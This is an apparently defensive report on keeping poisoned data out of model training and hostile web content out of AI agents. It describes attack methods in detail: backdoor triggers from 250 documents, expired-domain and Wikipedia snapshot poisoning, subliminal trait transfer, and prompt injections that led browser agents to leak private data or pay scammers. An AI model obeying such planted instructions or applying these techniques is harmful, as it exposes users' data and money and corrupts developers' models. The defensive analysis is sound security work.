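Training isn't a guaranteed solution either. Nasr and colleagues defeated three defences that rely on it, StruQ, MetaSecAlign and Circuit Breakers, at least 96% of the time. They attribute this to the developers having trained against attacks prepared in advance. In earlier work on image recognition, training gave lasting protection only when researchers improved the attacks along with the model, and even then only against the kinds of attack used in training. A laboratory that keeps attacking its own model during training could do better than the three defences, but a new kind of attack may still work.

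### What inspection costs an attacker

Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, not how much computing power or money that would take. Judging by some of their numbers, it wouldn't take much. The attack that learned from rewards used 32 sessions of five attempts each, or 160 texts per case. The competition paid an average of $500 in prizes per challenge.

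In a simple model, a detector most affects attackers who post the same line on thousands of pages and earn a little from each agent that obeys. Suppose a planted text misleads the agent 1% of the time, so an attacker needs 100 attempts on average. A detector that independently stops 90% of those attempts raises the average to 1,000, which could make the attack unprofitable.

The extra 900 attempts matter much less to someone who wants to empty one company's bank account. At the price Chen and colleagues give for their small detector, checking 1,000 draft texts against a private copy would cost about 18 cents. The attacker would also pay for trials on the main model, but the possible gain is far larger. The attacker will also choose wording that resembles the company's own documents, where the detector is least reliable.

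For this reason, inspection shouldn't be the only defense for an agent that can pay, delete or send things before anyone notices. A limit on what the agent can do, such as a list of approved payees, still holds when an attacker finds wording that passes inspection. CaMeL, for instance, stopped nearly all the newly generated attacks in *AutoDojo*, though agents using it completed far fewer tasks. An operator could reasonably rely on a good detector and a well-trained model if the agent only writes a comparison of vacuum cleaners, which the user can check before buying anything.

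## Which strategy keeps poisoned data out of training?

A developer who screens training data has some advantages over an operator who screens web pages for an agent. No user is waiting for an answer, so the developer can run a slow detector and discard many harmless pages along with the bad ones. The developer can also inspect both the data and the trained model after the attacker has chosen what to plant, which is why Anthropic calls poisoning "somewhat defense-favored."

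Mistakes in training are harder to contain than mistakes in what a finished model reads. Software can label an email as untrusted and check the label before making a payment. Training blends millions of documents into one set of internal numbers, and the labels are lost. A developer can still restrict what the finished model may do, but only checks on sources or content can keep the poison out of the model.

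### A backdoor from 250 documents

Researchers used to assume that an attacker needed to control a certain percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%, which would be 260 million tokens for a model trained on 260 billion. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tests whether the percentage matters.

The researchers trained models from scratch in four sizes, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion *parameters* (the internal numbers that training adjusts). The standard amount of data was about 20 tokens per parameter, or 12 billion tokens for the smallest model and 260 billion for the largest. They also trained other models of the two smaller sizes on half or twice the standard amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the data and repeated each combination three times, which made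 72 models.

The backdoor was meant to make a model write gibberish whenever it met a trigger, the word "SUDO" in angle brackets. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then 400 to 900 tokens chosen at random. To measure success, the researchers had each model continue 300 ordinary passages, with and without the trigger at the end, and compared the *perplexity* of the results:

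perplexity = exp(−(1/*n*) Σ ln *p*ᵢ)

Here *n* is the number of tokens in the continuation and *p*ᵢ is the probability the model gave the *i*-th token. If every token had a probability of 1 in 50, the perplexity would be 50. Perplexity is low for sensible text and high for random text.

A perplexity increase of more than 50 after the trigger meant that the text had clearly broken down. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 by the end of training at every model size. With 100 documents, the attack failed. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the smallest model's standard training data and 0.00016% of the largest model's. The attack still worked on the largest model, even though the poison was diluted more than twentyfold.

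A likely reason is that the extra clean text didn't contradict the poison. Hardly any ordinary document contains the trigger, so training on more of them does little to teach the model that sensible text should follow it. Souly and colleagues add that larger models learn from fewer examples, which may offset any dilution.

The number of poisoned examples was also the most important factor in *fine-tuning*, which is further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset. The researchers fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests, but planted examples in which it complied when a trigger followed the request. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to how often the backdoor worked.

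The study leaves open how far the pattern extends. Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, has nearly 3 trillion parameters, more than 200 times as many as the largest model in the experiment. Gibberish is also easy to teach, and Anthropic notes that earlier researchers found it harder to plant backdoors that insert flaws into code or get past a model's safeguards. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether the gibberish backdoor would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a separate experiment, they found that further training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor that switched a model from English to German.

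So the figure of 250 depends on the behaviour, the trigger and the length of the documents. Anthropic argues that attackers have always had more trouble getting any text into a training set than producing enough of it, since someone who could guarantee the inclusion of one page could make that page longer. But the result means defenders can't count on a larger dataset to protect them, because a growing dataset gives attackers more places to plant text without requiring them to plant more.

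### What a few hundred documents mean for filters and lists

If a filter catches a share *d* of poisoned documents, an attacker who wants 250 to get through has to plant about 250 / (1 − *d*).

| Share of poisoned documents caught | Documents the attacker must plant |
|---|---|
| None | 250 |
| 90% | 2,500 |
| 99% | 25,000 |
| 99.9% | 250,000 |

An attacker can cheaply generate 25,000 pages with a language model, but must also publish them where the developer will collect them. A campaign of that size is also easier to notice. If thousands of documents contain the same rare string, the developer can find them by counting unusual strings across the whole collection, even if each document looks harmless alone. This works less well if the trigger is an ordinary name or phrase.

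The table's figures apply only if the filter misses poisoned documents at random. If attackers can test their drafts on a copy of the filter, as they can with many run-time detectors, they can find a form that always passes. They would then need to plant only 250 documents, however well the filter did in its developer's tests.

False alarms matter much less in training than at run time. If an average document has 1,000 tokens, a set of 260 billion tokens contains 260 million documents. A filter that wrongly rejects 1% of them will discard 2.6 million harmless documents to catch a couple of hundred poisoned ones. Users wouldn't tolerate an agent that discarded 1% of their harmless email, but a developer can usually replace 1% of a training set. Developers can therefore set a much stricter threshold, as long as the losses don't fall mainly on one language or subject.

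A whitelist of thousands of well-run sites can still fail if one of them lets strangers post 250 pages. Suppose a developer approves 1,000 sites, and an attacker has a 0.5% chance of getting enough text onto any one of them before the developer collects it. If those chances are independent, the attacker has a 99.3% chance (1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰) of succeeding on at least one site. With ten approved sites, the chance is only 4.9%, but ten sites rarely have enough text to train a large model.

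A developer could reduce this risk by limiting how much text any one site contributes. If 250 pages of a certain length are enough to poison a model and each site may supply only 25 of them, the attacker has to place pages on ten sites. The limit should count tokens instead of pages, or the attacker will write longer pages. It would also exclude most of the text from large, useful sites such as Wikipedia, so the developer would need exceptions for the sites where poison is easiest to hide.

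### Approved addresses with new owners

Even a carefully chosen web address can later serve different content. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) measured how cheaply an attacker could exploit this in ten public collections of pictures. The collections were mainly lists of web addresses, most of them paired with captions, from which users had to download the pictures themselves.

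In 2023 an attacker could have spent $60 on expired domains to control 0.01% of the LAION-400M collection, or roughly 40,000 of its about 400 million pictures. Researchers tested smaller attacks on a private copy so that nobody else received the poisoned pictures. Replacing 1,000 pictures made a model misidentify a chosen image 60% of the time. A similar attack made an image generator's safety filter classify a chosen harmless picture as unsafe more than 90% of the time.

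New collections had the same problem. On the day COYO-700M came out, an attacker could have bought the domains behind 0.1% of its pictures for less than $1,000, because domains had expired during the almost one year it took to compile the list. To find out whether anyone still downloaded the older collections, Carlini and colleagues bought some of their expired domains and recorded the requests sent to them. In six months, they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They found no sign that anyone had already carried out the attack.

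Checking each picture against a published hash would stop this attack, but it would also reject pictures with harmless changes. Of the 3.3 million pictures in one 2018 collection, about 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million had exactly the same bytes. A strict check would therefore have discarded about 60% of the pictures still online, although website owners may only have resized or compressed many of them.

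Carlini and colleagues warned the maintainers of the ten collections, and six then got hashes. The researchers also added a hash check to the most popular download program, which accounted for about three-quarters of the requests they recorded, but the check was optional. Three large collections released after the paper's first version still had no hashes when the researchers revised it. Two older collections had included hashes for years, but nearly all the programs people used to download them ignored the hashes.

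### Edits timed for a snapshot

A whitelist that includes Wikipedia can still let poisoned data into training. Volunteers remove most vandalism quickly, but AI developers generally train on periodic copies of the encyclopedia instead of the live pages. An attacker who edits an article just before the copying software reaches it can get the edit into the copy, where it will stay even if a volunteer removes it from the live page ten minutes later.

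Carlini and colleagues found that the timing was easy to predict. English Wikipedia made copies on the 1st and 20th of each month, and the software went through the articles in a fixed order at a steady pace. If *t*₀ is the start of the new copy and *s*₀ the start of the previous one, and the software reached an article at time *s* last time, it will reach that article this time at about

*t* ≈ *t*₀ + (*s* − *s*₀)

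This prediction was usually correct within about half an hour. The time of the previous visit was uncertain by up to another half an hour, so an attacker might have to make the edit an hour early. About 32% of removals took longer than an hour. From these figures, Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could get malicious edits into 6.5% of articles. Across other languages, the median estimate was 8.2% and the highest about 25%.

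The estimates come from Wikipedia's public records, and no one edited articles to test them. A real attacker would poison far fewer articles, because Wikipedia limits how fast people can edit and blocks vandals. But English Wikipedia has millions of articles, so even a thousandth of the estimated success rate would put more than 250 poisoned articles into the copy used for training.

Hashes wouldn't help here, because the official copy already contains the vandalism. Carlini and colleagues suggested copying the articles in random order, or holding each copy back and applying any corrections that trusted editors made in the meantime. Volunteers reverse about half of all vandalism within five minutes and about 90% within a day, so a day's delay would remove most of the vandalism in the copy. The delay gives people time to inspect the content, so Wikipedia's value as a trusted source depends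 on content inspection. Delaying the copy fails if the poison looks like a normal edit that nobody has reason to reverse.

### A liking for owls

A growing share of training text comes from other models. Developers often use *distillation*, training a "student" model to imitate the outputs of a "teacher". They usually filter the outputs to remove anything they don't want the student to learn. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) showed that the student can still pick up the teacher's traits from text unrelated to them.

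The main experiment worked as follows:

1. The researchers took a model and instructed it to love owls. This was the teacher.
2. They asked the teacher to write sequences of numbers, such as "285, 574, 384".
3. They discarded every answer that didn't follow a strict format, so that only numbers remained.
4. They fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on the numbers. This was the student.
5. They asked the student questions such as what its favourite animal was.

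The student chose owls much more often than the original model did. A control student, trained on numbers from a teacher without the instruction, did not show the same change. The effect also appeared with other animals and with trees, and when the teacher wrote code or worked through math problems instead of listing numbers. A teacher that gave harmful answers to ordinary questions could also pass on that behavior, even after the researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666.

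The researchers looked for traces of the traits in the data by reading many examples and by asking language models to classify them, but neither method worked reliably. The traits passed to the student only if it came from the same base model as the teacher. Numbers from a teacher built on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano affected students built on GPT-4.1 nano but not students built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did affect each other, probably because OpenAI had developed both from the same earlier model.

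Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that helps explain this. If a teacher and student start from the same internal numbers, one sufficiently small step of training on any of the teacher's outputs moves the student towards the teacher. A toy model with two internal numbers, *u* and *v*, shows the idea. Both numbers start at zero. The model's preference for owls is *u* + *v*, and its answer to a number question is 2*u* + *v*. Training the teacher to prefer owls raises both *u* and *v* to 0.1, which also unintentionally changes its answer to the number question from 0 to 0.3.

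The student starts with *u* and *v* at zero and learns to copy the answer 0.3. The usual training method, *gradient descent*, changes each internal number in proportion to its effect on the answer, so *u* rises twice as fast as *v*. After a small step, *u* might be 0.06 and *v* 0.03. The student's liking for owls has then risen from 0 to 0.09, although it was trained only on an answer to a number question.

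The same thing happens with billions of internal numbers. Let **Δ** be the small change that turned the original model into the teacher, and let *J* be a table of how strongly each internal number affects the output on some text. The teacher's output then differs from the student's by about *J***Δ**. If training reduces the squared difference, the student's step is proportional to *J*ᵀ*J***Δ**. The overlap between this step and the teacher's change is

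**Δ** · *J*ᵀ*J***Δ** = ‖*J***Δ**‖²

which can never be negative, whatever the text is about.

The same internal numbers have different effects in an unrelated model. If a student's liking for owls were *u* − 3*v* instead, the step above would lower it to −0.03. The theorem covers only one small step, so it doesn't predict how strongly a student will pick up a trait after thousands of steps.

Cloud and colleagues conclude that filtering may be unable to stop this kind of transmission, even in principle. A record of where the data came from is much more useful. A developer who knows which model wrote a list of numbers, and what that model was built from, can tell whether a hidden transfer is likely even if the text shows no sign of it. The developer still has to test the teacher model for bad traits, because the record doesn't show them. The record also has to be accurate, and people who post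 text online rarely say which model helped them write it.

### Poison that works only when diluted

Instead of relying on filters, a developer might train a small model on each new dataset and check how it behaves. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that this test can miss poison that takes effect only once the developer adds clean data.

In one experiment, researchers told the model Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. They kept only answers that were lists of whole numbers, so the data contained no German words. A student model trained on these lists never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 clean lists, which the same model had written for other users without the instruction. A student trained on the mixture answered in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and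 to none that mentioned other names. Training longer on the 5,000 poisoned lists had no such effect, and training on 20 times as many poisoned lists without clean ones produced German answers at most 4% of the time.

Their explanation is that the poisoned lists leave the cause of the trait unclear. In these lists, the number task and the name Michael always appear together. Training takes the easier route and links German to the number task, which has no effect in ordinary conversation. The clean lists contain the same task without the trait, so they rule the task out and leave the name as the explanation. Clarke and colleagues express this in a simple formula for the share of the trait that the student shows when it meets the trigger:

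*L* = 1 / (1 + *c*/*n*ₚ + *c*/(*a* + *q* *n*꜀))

Here *n*ₚ and *n*꜀ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and *q* measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1. The constants *a* and *c* represent how hard it is for training to link the trait to the task and to the trigger, respectively. The values used here, *a* = 50 and *c* = 1,500, are illustrative. With 5,000 poisoned examples and no clean ones, *L* is 3%. Adding 100,000 clean examples of the same kind raises *L* to 76%. If the clean examples are unrelated, *q* is 0 and *L* stays at 3%.

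The experiments showed the same dependence on similar data. When Clarke and colleagues replaced all the clean lists with general instructions and answers, the student stopped answering in German. The effect also appeared without a hidden signal from a teacher, in a test that used examples of a model cheating on tasks. Each example included a prompt to care only about passing the grading script. After training on these examples alone, the model gave harmful answers 6.7% of the time under that prompt, compared with 4.3% for the original model. The rate rose to 15.7% when the examples made up a fifth of a mixture with honest answers to similar tasks.

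These results come from small models, datasets that the researchers built themselves, and fine-tuning instead of training from scratch. They also don't show that clean data usually makes poison worse, since it made little difference in Souly and colleagues' experiments, and other researchers have found that it can weaken an attack. But they show that a developer can't always judge a dataset by testing it alone. Both strategies have this problem. A filter that scores one document at a time can't account for the rest of the collection, and a whitelist can admit poison from one supplier and the matching clean data from another. Testing a model trained on the full mixture would be more informative, but it takes more resources and will still miss the backdoor if no test contains the trigger.

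Clarke and colleagues suggest removing or standardising features specific to one source, such as a template or a tag naming the model that wrote the text. A developer who tracks provenance by writing the supplier's name at the top of every training document adds such a feature, and the name can become the trigger. It is safer to keep the record in a separate file that the model never sees.

Harmful data can also pass inspection even without clean data. A stress test in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) showed that a model with enough attempts could write training data that passed a screen similar to Anthropic's and still made a small research model misbehave.

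### Removing a whole subject

Filters have done much better at keeping a model from learning a subject. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) wanted to stop openly released models from learning facts that could help someone make a biological weapon. Anyone who downloads such a model can retrain it and easily remove safeguards added at the end of training, so the researchers removed the relevant text before training.

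The filter has two stages. The first checks each document for terms from a list of specialist vocabulary and passes those with fewer than two, which is about 92% of documents. A small classifier then examines the rest and rejects those that seem to be about the dangerous subject instead of biology in general. Running the filter took less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model. In a stricter version, the researchers skipped the classifier and removed every document with two or more of the terms, or about 8% of the main training set.

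Researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on the filtered data and tested them with questions on related but less dangerous knowledge. The filtered models did much worse on these questions than a model trained on all the data, and about as well on unrelated subjects. They still lagged behind the unfiltered model after the researchers tried to restore the missing knowledge with up to 10,000 training steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. Safeguards added after training had failed at least ten times sooner.

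Moonshot got a more modest result when it removed material about cyberattacks from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that a version trained with that material solved 90.5% of the tasks on the company's test of exploiting real software flaws, while the released version solved 81%. The failure rate doubled, but the released version still did far better than its predecessor, Kimi K3, which solved 33.3%.

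The effect was probably so small for two reasons. First, Maier explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) that Moonshot removed security material from the later stages of training but kept general programming tasks. Much of the skill needed to exploit a flaw is ordinary programming skill, which the company had good reason to keep. Second, K3.1 Pro builds on Kimi K3, so it started with whatever K3 had already learned about hacking. By contrast, O'Brien and colleagues trained their models from scratch and removed specialised facts that a model can hardly work out from the rest of biology.

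Filtering out a subject is easier than catching a disguised attack because most people who write about the subject aren't trying to get past the filter. A virologist uses the field's normal terms so that other virologists can find the paper. Someone planting a backdoor can choose any wording, and the owl experiment shows that the relevant signal may not be in the meaning of the words.

A subject filter can also work even if it misses some documents. If a collection has a million documents on a subject and the filter removes 99% of them, the model trains on only 10,000 and will probably know much less about the subject. But if an attacker plants 25,000 poisoned documents and the same filter removes 99% of those, the remaining 250 may be enough for the attack to succeed.

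Finally, the developer can test a subject filter by asking the model about the subject. But a test for a backdoor has to include the trigger, or something close to it, and only the attacker knows the trigger. A poisoned model may pass every test the developer thinks of.

Even successful subject filtering affects only what a model learns in training. When O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models a passage containing the answer to a question, the models could use it about as well as an unfiltered model. Adding a safeguard that disrupts how a model processes dangerous material reduced this ability, but the safeguard failed when the researchers both retrained the model and supplied the passage. An agent with a search tool can find such passages itself.

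## Do source lists work for agents that browse and use tools?

Developers can take months to choose which sites to collect training text from, but an agent chooses pages during the task, often from search results that neither the user nor the operator has seen. An agent may also click, type and call other software, so its source list has to cover what it may read, where it may act and which tools it may use.

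### Domain lists in search and fetch tools

Developers can attach a domain list to many search tools. With Claude's tool, they can name either allowed or blocked domains, but not both, according to Anthropic's *Web search tool* documentation. An entry can include a path, such as example.com/blog, so a shopping agent could read a manufacturer's manuals and skip its customer forum if they have separate paths. But a path can't separate an article from the comments beneath it. Makers differ in which lists they support. Posit, whose programming library works with several models, lists allowed domains as available for OpenAI and Claude, and blocked domains for Claude and Google.

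How the software matches an address to the list also matters. In a tool from Docker, which makes software for running programs in isolation, the entry example.com covers docs.example.com but not badexample.com. Vulners' *Claude Code has a Domain Validation Bypass* reports that Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, once checked only whether an address began with a trusted name. An attacker could have got past this check by registering a longer domain that started with the same characters. Anthropic's *Web fetch tool* warns that a domain can also be spelt with lookalike letters from a different alphabet. This mainly threatens blocklists, because the lookalike doesn't match the blocked name. It gets past a whitelist only if someone copies the lookalike into the list.

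Anthropic's fetch tool, which opens web pages, also requires that a page's address has already appeared in the conversation, such as in a user's message or a search result (Willison, 2025). An attacker therefore can't get the model to leak private data by writing it into a new address and opening that address. But developers often paste outside text into the user's message, which weakens this protection because the tool accepts any address there.

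Searching and fetching can also follow different lists. When Claude Desktop runs through another company's service, a network whitelist controls which pages it fetches, but that company's servers run the searches (Anthropic's *Web search and web fetch*). An administrator who sets only the network list leaves search results unrestricted.

Companies keep similar lists of tools, often called registries. Many agents find their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting them to other software. An MCP server sends the agent each tool's name and a description in ordinary prose, which the model reads to decide when to use the tool. Administrators can approve certain servers and block the rest.

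### Chrome's list for each task

Under the *same-origin policy*, browsers normally let a script on one page read data only from pages with the same *origin*, meaning the same scheme (http or https), host name and port number. A hostile page in one tab therefore can't read the bank account open in the next. The user can still read both tabs and copy text between them. An agent in the browser may be able to do the same, so an attacker who misleads the agent may get around the policy.

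Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, describes a design in which the browser builds a new list for every task:

1. The model that plans the task proposes sites to use.
2. A separate function decides which of them are relevant. It never sees the content of untrusted pages, so a page can't address instructions to it.
3. The browser puts each accepted site in one of two sets. The agent may read the *read-only* sites, and may also click and type on the *read-writable* ones.
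4. If a page contains an advert from a site in neither set, the browser leaves the advert out of what it sends to the model.
5. If the agent wants to move to a new site later, a model checks that the site is relevant before the browser opens it.

Chrome also stops the agent from opening an address the model has composed, unless it is a known public one. The agent must ask the user before it visits certain sensitive sites, such as banking or medical sites, and it is meant to ask before it buys something or sends a message.

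Unlike an ordinary whitelist, this design doesn't require anyone to approve sites in advance. But the function in step 2 tests whether a site is relevant, not whether it is trustworthy. For someone comparing vacuum cleaners, a Reddit thread is relevant even if a stranger has planted text in it to mislead the agent. The sets mainly limit which private data a misled agent can reach and where it can send that data. Untrusted pages that the planner has read may also be able to influence the proposals that the function evaluates.

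### Carrying data between sites

Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026), in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, tested seven browsers with built-in agents in January and February 2026. The table shows what each agent could read besides the page in front of it. (A page can display another site's page inside a frame, as many do with adverts.)

| Agent | Frames from other sites | Tabs from other sites |
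|---|---|---|
| Brave Leo AI | No | With the user's permission |
| ChatGPT Atlas | No | Only through its memory of chats |
| ChatGPT Atlas, Agent Mode | Yes | No |
| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | With the user's permission |
| Claude for Chrome | Yes | With the user's permission |
| Edge with Copilot | No | Yes |
| Firefox AI Mode | No | No |
| Perplexity Comet | Yes | No |

The researchers demonstrated a complete cross-site data theft on ChatGPT Atlas in Agent Mode. The user visited a hostile page that showed another site's page in a frame and asked for a summary. A planted instruction led the agent to include the framed content and enter the summary in a form, which sent it to the attacker. Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Comet met the conditions for the same attack, but the researchers didn't carry it out in full on them. The attack works only if the sensitive site lets other pages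 frame it.

Chrome's agent read frames from other sites even though Google had described a way to hide irrelevant ones two months earlier. This is probably because Google's first version tracked only the read-writable set. Roesner and Kohlbrenner also point out that Google hasn't explained how Chrome decides what is relevant, or how well that decision resists hostile input. They advise particular caution with Claude for Chrome because it can run its own scripts in web pages, although Anthropic blocks it from some sensitive sites, such as banks. The University of Washington, where both researchers work, reports that the least risky browser, Firefox AI Mode, also had the most limited abilities.

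Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers*, measured how often such attacks succeed. Their agents first did a task with private data on an imitation of a bank, pharmacy or similar site, then a second task on an imitation of X, Discord, GitHub, Reddit or Google Forms, where the researchers had planted an instruction to reveal the data. A run counted as a violation only if the agent wrote exactly the requested data. ChatGPT Atlas, running GPT-5.5, did so in 99 of 150 runs.

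BrowserOS, an open-source browser running GPT-5.4, leaked data to the Reddit pages in 3–42% of runs, depending on the kind of site that held the data. After a language model repeatedly revised the instructions, the range rose to 31–73%. Newer models would probably comply less often.

A whitelist wouldn't have prevented these leaks, because a user might reasonably approve both the bank and Reddit. The harm came from moving data from one to the other. An operator could list the permitted transfers instead, but with 50 approved sites there are 2,450 possible transfers (50 × 49) to consider. Wang and colleagues built a defence, SOPGuard, that labels data with its origin and asks the user before the agent writes it to a different one. It cut the violation rate to zero in their tests and added 2–6% to the running time. But a user who asks an agent to collect ingredients from a recipe site and order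 them from a grocer would have to confirm the transfer, which brings back the problem of too many confirmation requests.

Leaks can happen without an attacker. Wang and colleagues asked BrowserOS to summarise a page and write the summary in a text box on it. When the page included a frame showing another site, the agent copied that site's data into the box every time. When the agent visited the two sites one after the other, without planted instructions, they saw no such leaks. *AgentTell* (2026) studied a subtler leak over 9,760 sessions, in which an agent's choices on one site reveal something it learned on another. For example, an agent that has seen a low bank balance might sort a shop's products by price, and the shop could infer that the user is short of money. SOPGuard compares the labels on data that the agent writes, so it would probably miss this.

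### How approved sources become unsafe

An approved site may publish text by people nobody approved. The Reddit comment that misled Comet is one example. Khodayari and colleagues found 2,124 planted instructions in job adverts and other material that outsiders had supplied to just 25 sites. An operator who removed those sites from a list would also lose the genuine adverts.

An approved domain can also change hands. In September 2025 the security company Noma reported a flaw in Agentforce, Salesforce's system for business agents. Salesforce's customers can put a form for potential buyers on their websites, and the answers go into their sales records. Noma's researchers submitted instructions as an answer in such a form. When an employee later asked the agent about the entry, it gathered other customers' details and placed them in the address of an image. Displaying the image would send the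 details to whoever controlled the domain in that address.

Salesforce let its pages load images only from a list of approved sites, as Willison (2025) explains. But one domain on the list had expired, and Noma's researchers registered it for $5, according to BeyondMachines, a security news site. The domain became, in Noma's words, "a trusted exfiltration channel", as Salesforce Ben reports. The list limited where data could be sent, not what the agent could read. The hostile text came from the company's own records, so no list of websites would have kept it out.

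Salesforce has since recovered the domain and stopped its agents from sending output to addresses that are not on a trusted list (The Hacker News, 2025). The new list will fail the same way if one of its domains expires unnoticed.

A user or administrator usually approves a tool after seeing its description, but the server can later send a different one. The security company Invariant Labs demonstrated this in April 2025 with a tool that offered a random fact each day. After the user had approved it, the server replaced the description with one containing hidden instructions, and the agent sent the user's WhatsApp history to the attacker. Software can catch such a change by storing a hash of the approved description and checking later descriptions against it.

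But a tool can become malicious while its description stays the same. In September 2025 another security company, Koi, reported on postmark-mcp, an unofficial tool for sending email through a service called Postmark. It worked normally for 15 versions, and then a new version began sending hidden copies of users' emails to the tool's developer. Staying on an older version would have protected users, but they would have missed any security fixes. If a tool runs on someone else's server, its users can't even choose to stay on an older version.

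Finally, an approved site can forward visitors elsewhere. The security company Tenable reported in November 2025 that ChatGPT treated all links to bing.com as safe. Bing's search results use bing.com addresses that forward visitors to the page they clicked on, so a link that passed the check could lead to an unapproved site. Software can prevent this by checking every address along the way against the list, not just the first, but this also blocks harmless forwarding, such as when a company moves to a new domain. Docker's tool also removes custom headers, which may contain passwords, when a page forwards it to a different host.

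### What people have planted on live websites

Most of the instructions that researchers have found on live websites are crude, and few try to steal anything. Besides the 1.2 billion addresses from a public web archive, Khodayari and colleagues searched two databases of internet servers, which brought the total to 15,387 instructions. They assigned each instruction one or more purposes:

| Purpose | Instructions |
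|---|---|
| Disrupting the system, mostly by making it write nonsense | 8,894 |
| Protecting personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 |
| Detecting AI visitors | 3,096 |
| Replacing the task for no clear purpose | 2,632 |
| Promoting a product, person or site | 1,521 |
| Revealing secrets or the developer's instructions | 13 |

Google also found little sophistication when it searched the archive itself, though malicious instructions rose 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. The archive leaves out most social media, where strangers write nearly everything. The security company Forcepoint found the same templates on several domains, which it took as a sign of organised tools, but neither company found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns (Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*).

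*Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) describes two campaigns that the security company Zscaler had documented on live sites by July 2026. One site posed as software documentation and told programming agents to buy a $3 licence key with cryptocurrency. The other imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and told agents that it was the authoritative site. Zscaler tested the payment scam on an agent run separately with 26 different models, and four of the models paid.

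A whitelist of official documentation and the real DeBank address would have excluded both sites. Lists work best against impostors like these, which can copy a site's appearance but not its domain.

Blocklists could also exclude many of the 12,075 instructions that Khodayari and colleagues found in the web archive, because these came from only 285 of 24.8 million hosts. Of the affected pages with an archived copy from a year earlier, 66% already contained such an instruction, so a blocklist several months out of date would still catch many of them. But it would also exclude all the useful pages on those hosts and, like Safe Browsing, lag behind new sites.

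### What a narrow list costs

A narrow source list hurts an agent less when useful pages can replace one another. Suppose each useful page has probability *a* of being on the list, independently of the others. If an agent needs all of *k* particular pages, the probability that the list includes them all is *aᵏ*. If any one of *m* pages would do, the probability that the list includes at least one is 1 − (1 − *a*)ᵐ.

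If a task needs ten particular pages, an agent limited to a list with 90% of the useful pages could finish it only 35% of the time. But a list with just 30% of the useful pages would be enough 97% of the time if any one of ten pages had the answer. A narrow list will hardly affect someone looking up the boiling point of ethanol, but it may exclude the one forum where owners of a particular vacuum cleaner discuss how it copes with long dog hair.

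This may help explain why Co-STORM's reports scored almost as well after Zhang and colleagues blocked eight user-written sites. Its questions were broad, and other pages could supply much of the missing information.

Strict source rules can also stop agents from completing legitimate tasks when the rules restrict actions instead of reading. *Agentic AI Defense* (Yocam, Vaidyan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that treats text decoded from images as untrusted and stops it from causing sensitive actions. Agents completed 67% of legitimate tasks under the strict rule. They completed 100%, with no loss of protection, once the researchers added a way to mark particular data as trusted and record the decision. The test was small and didn't involve a domain list, but a similar procedure could help there. An agent could request a page that isn't on the list, and the operator could approve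 it for one task and record why.

A source list interferes least with an agent's work when someone can name every source it needs in advance. An agent that answers questions about a company's invoices may need only the accounting system, the supplier records and a folder of contracts. If it requests anything else, it has probably made a mistake or come under attack, so refusing by default blocks very little useful work.

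But the Salesforce case shows that a company's own records aren't necessarily safe to read. A web form, an incoming email or an invoice can put a stranger's words into an approved database. An operator should approve records based on who can write to them, not where they are stored. For instance, the agent could take payment terms only from fields that employees fill in, and treat a customer's message like any other outside text.

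Web research is at the other extreme, because users often want pages that nobody involved has heard of. A list can still work in a field with established publishers. A lawyer might accept an agent that reads only statutes and published judgments, and a doctor might accept one that reads only medical journals and regulators' notices. Someone choosing a vacuum cleaner has no comparable list of sources, because the most useful evidence comes from owners whom nobody can vet. In that case, a whitelist is more useful for restricting the agent's actions, such as entering payment details, than for restricting what it reads.

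### Weighing sources against one another

Instead of accepting or rejecting each page, an agent can read many pages and give more weight to reliable ones. ReliabilityRAG, a design from 2025 for systems that answer questions from search results, combines such weights with a test of agreement. It works roughly like this:

1. The model answers the question from each page separately, so an instruction on one page can't affect how it reads the others.
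2. Software compares the answers and notes which ones contradict each other.
3. It looks for the largest group of pages with no contradictions, and prefers pages that it has reason to consider reliable, such as those near the top of the search results.
4. The model writes the final answer from that group.

Step 3 looks for the largest group of pages in which no two contradict each other. Mathematicians call this a *maximum independent set*, treating pages as dots and contradictions as lines between them. With ten pages, software can try all 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible groups. With 50 pages there are about 10¹⁵ groups, so it needs a shortcut, such as testing random samples of pages.

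A simplified version with numerical weights shows when this helps. Suppose a search returns ten pages, the first has a weight of 1, and each later one has 0.9 times the weight of the page before it. The top four pages then have a total weight of 3.44, and the other six have a total of 3.07. The honest pages therefore outweigh the false ones if an attacker controls the bottom six, but not if the attacker controls the top four. Search rankings are a good measure of reliability only while attackers find it hard to rise in them. In both of Zscaler's campaigns, the attackers began by pushing their sites up the search results.

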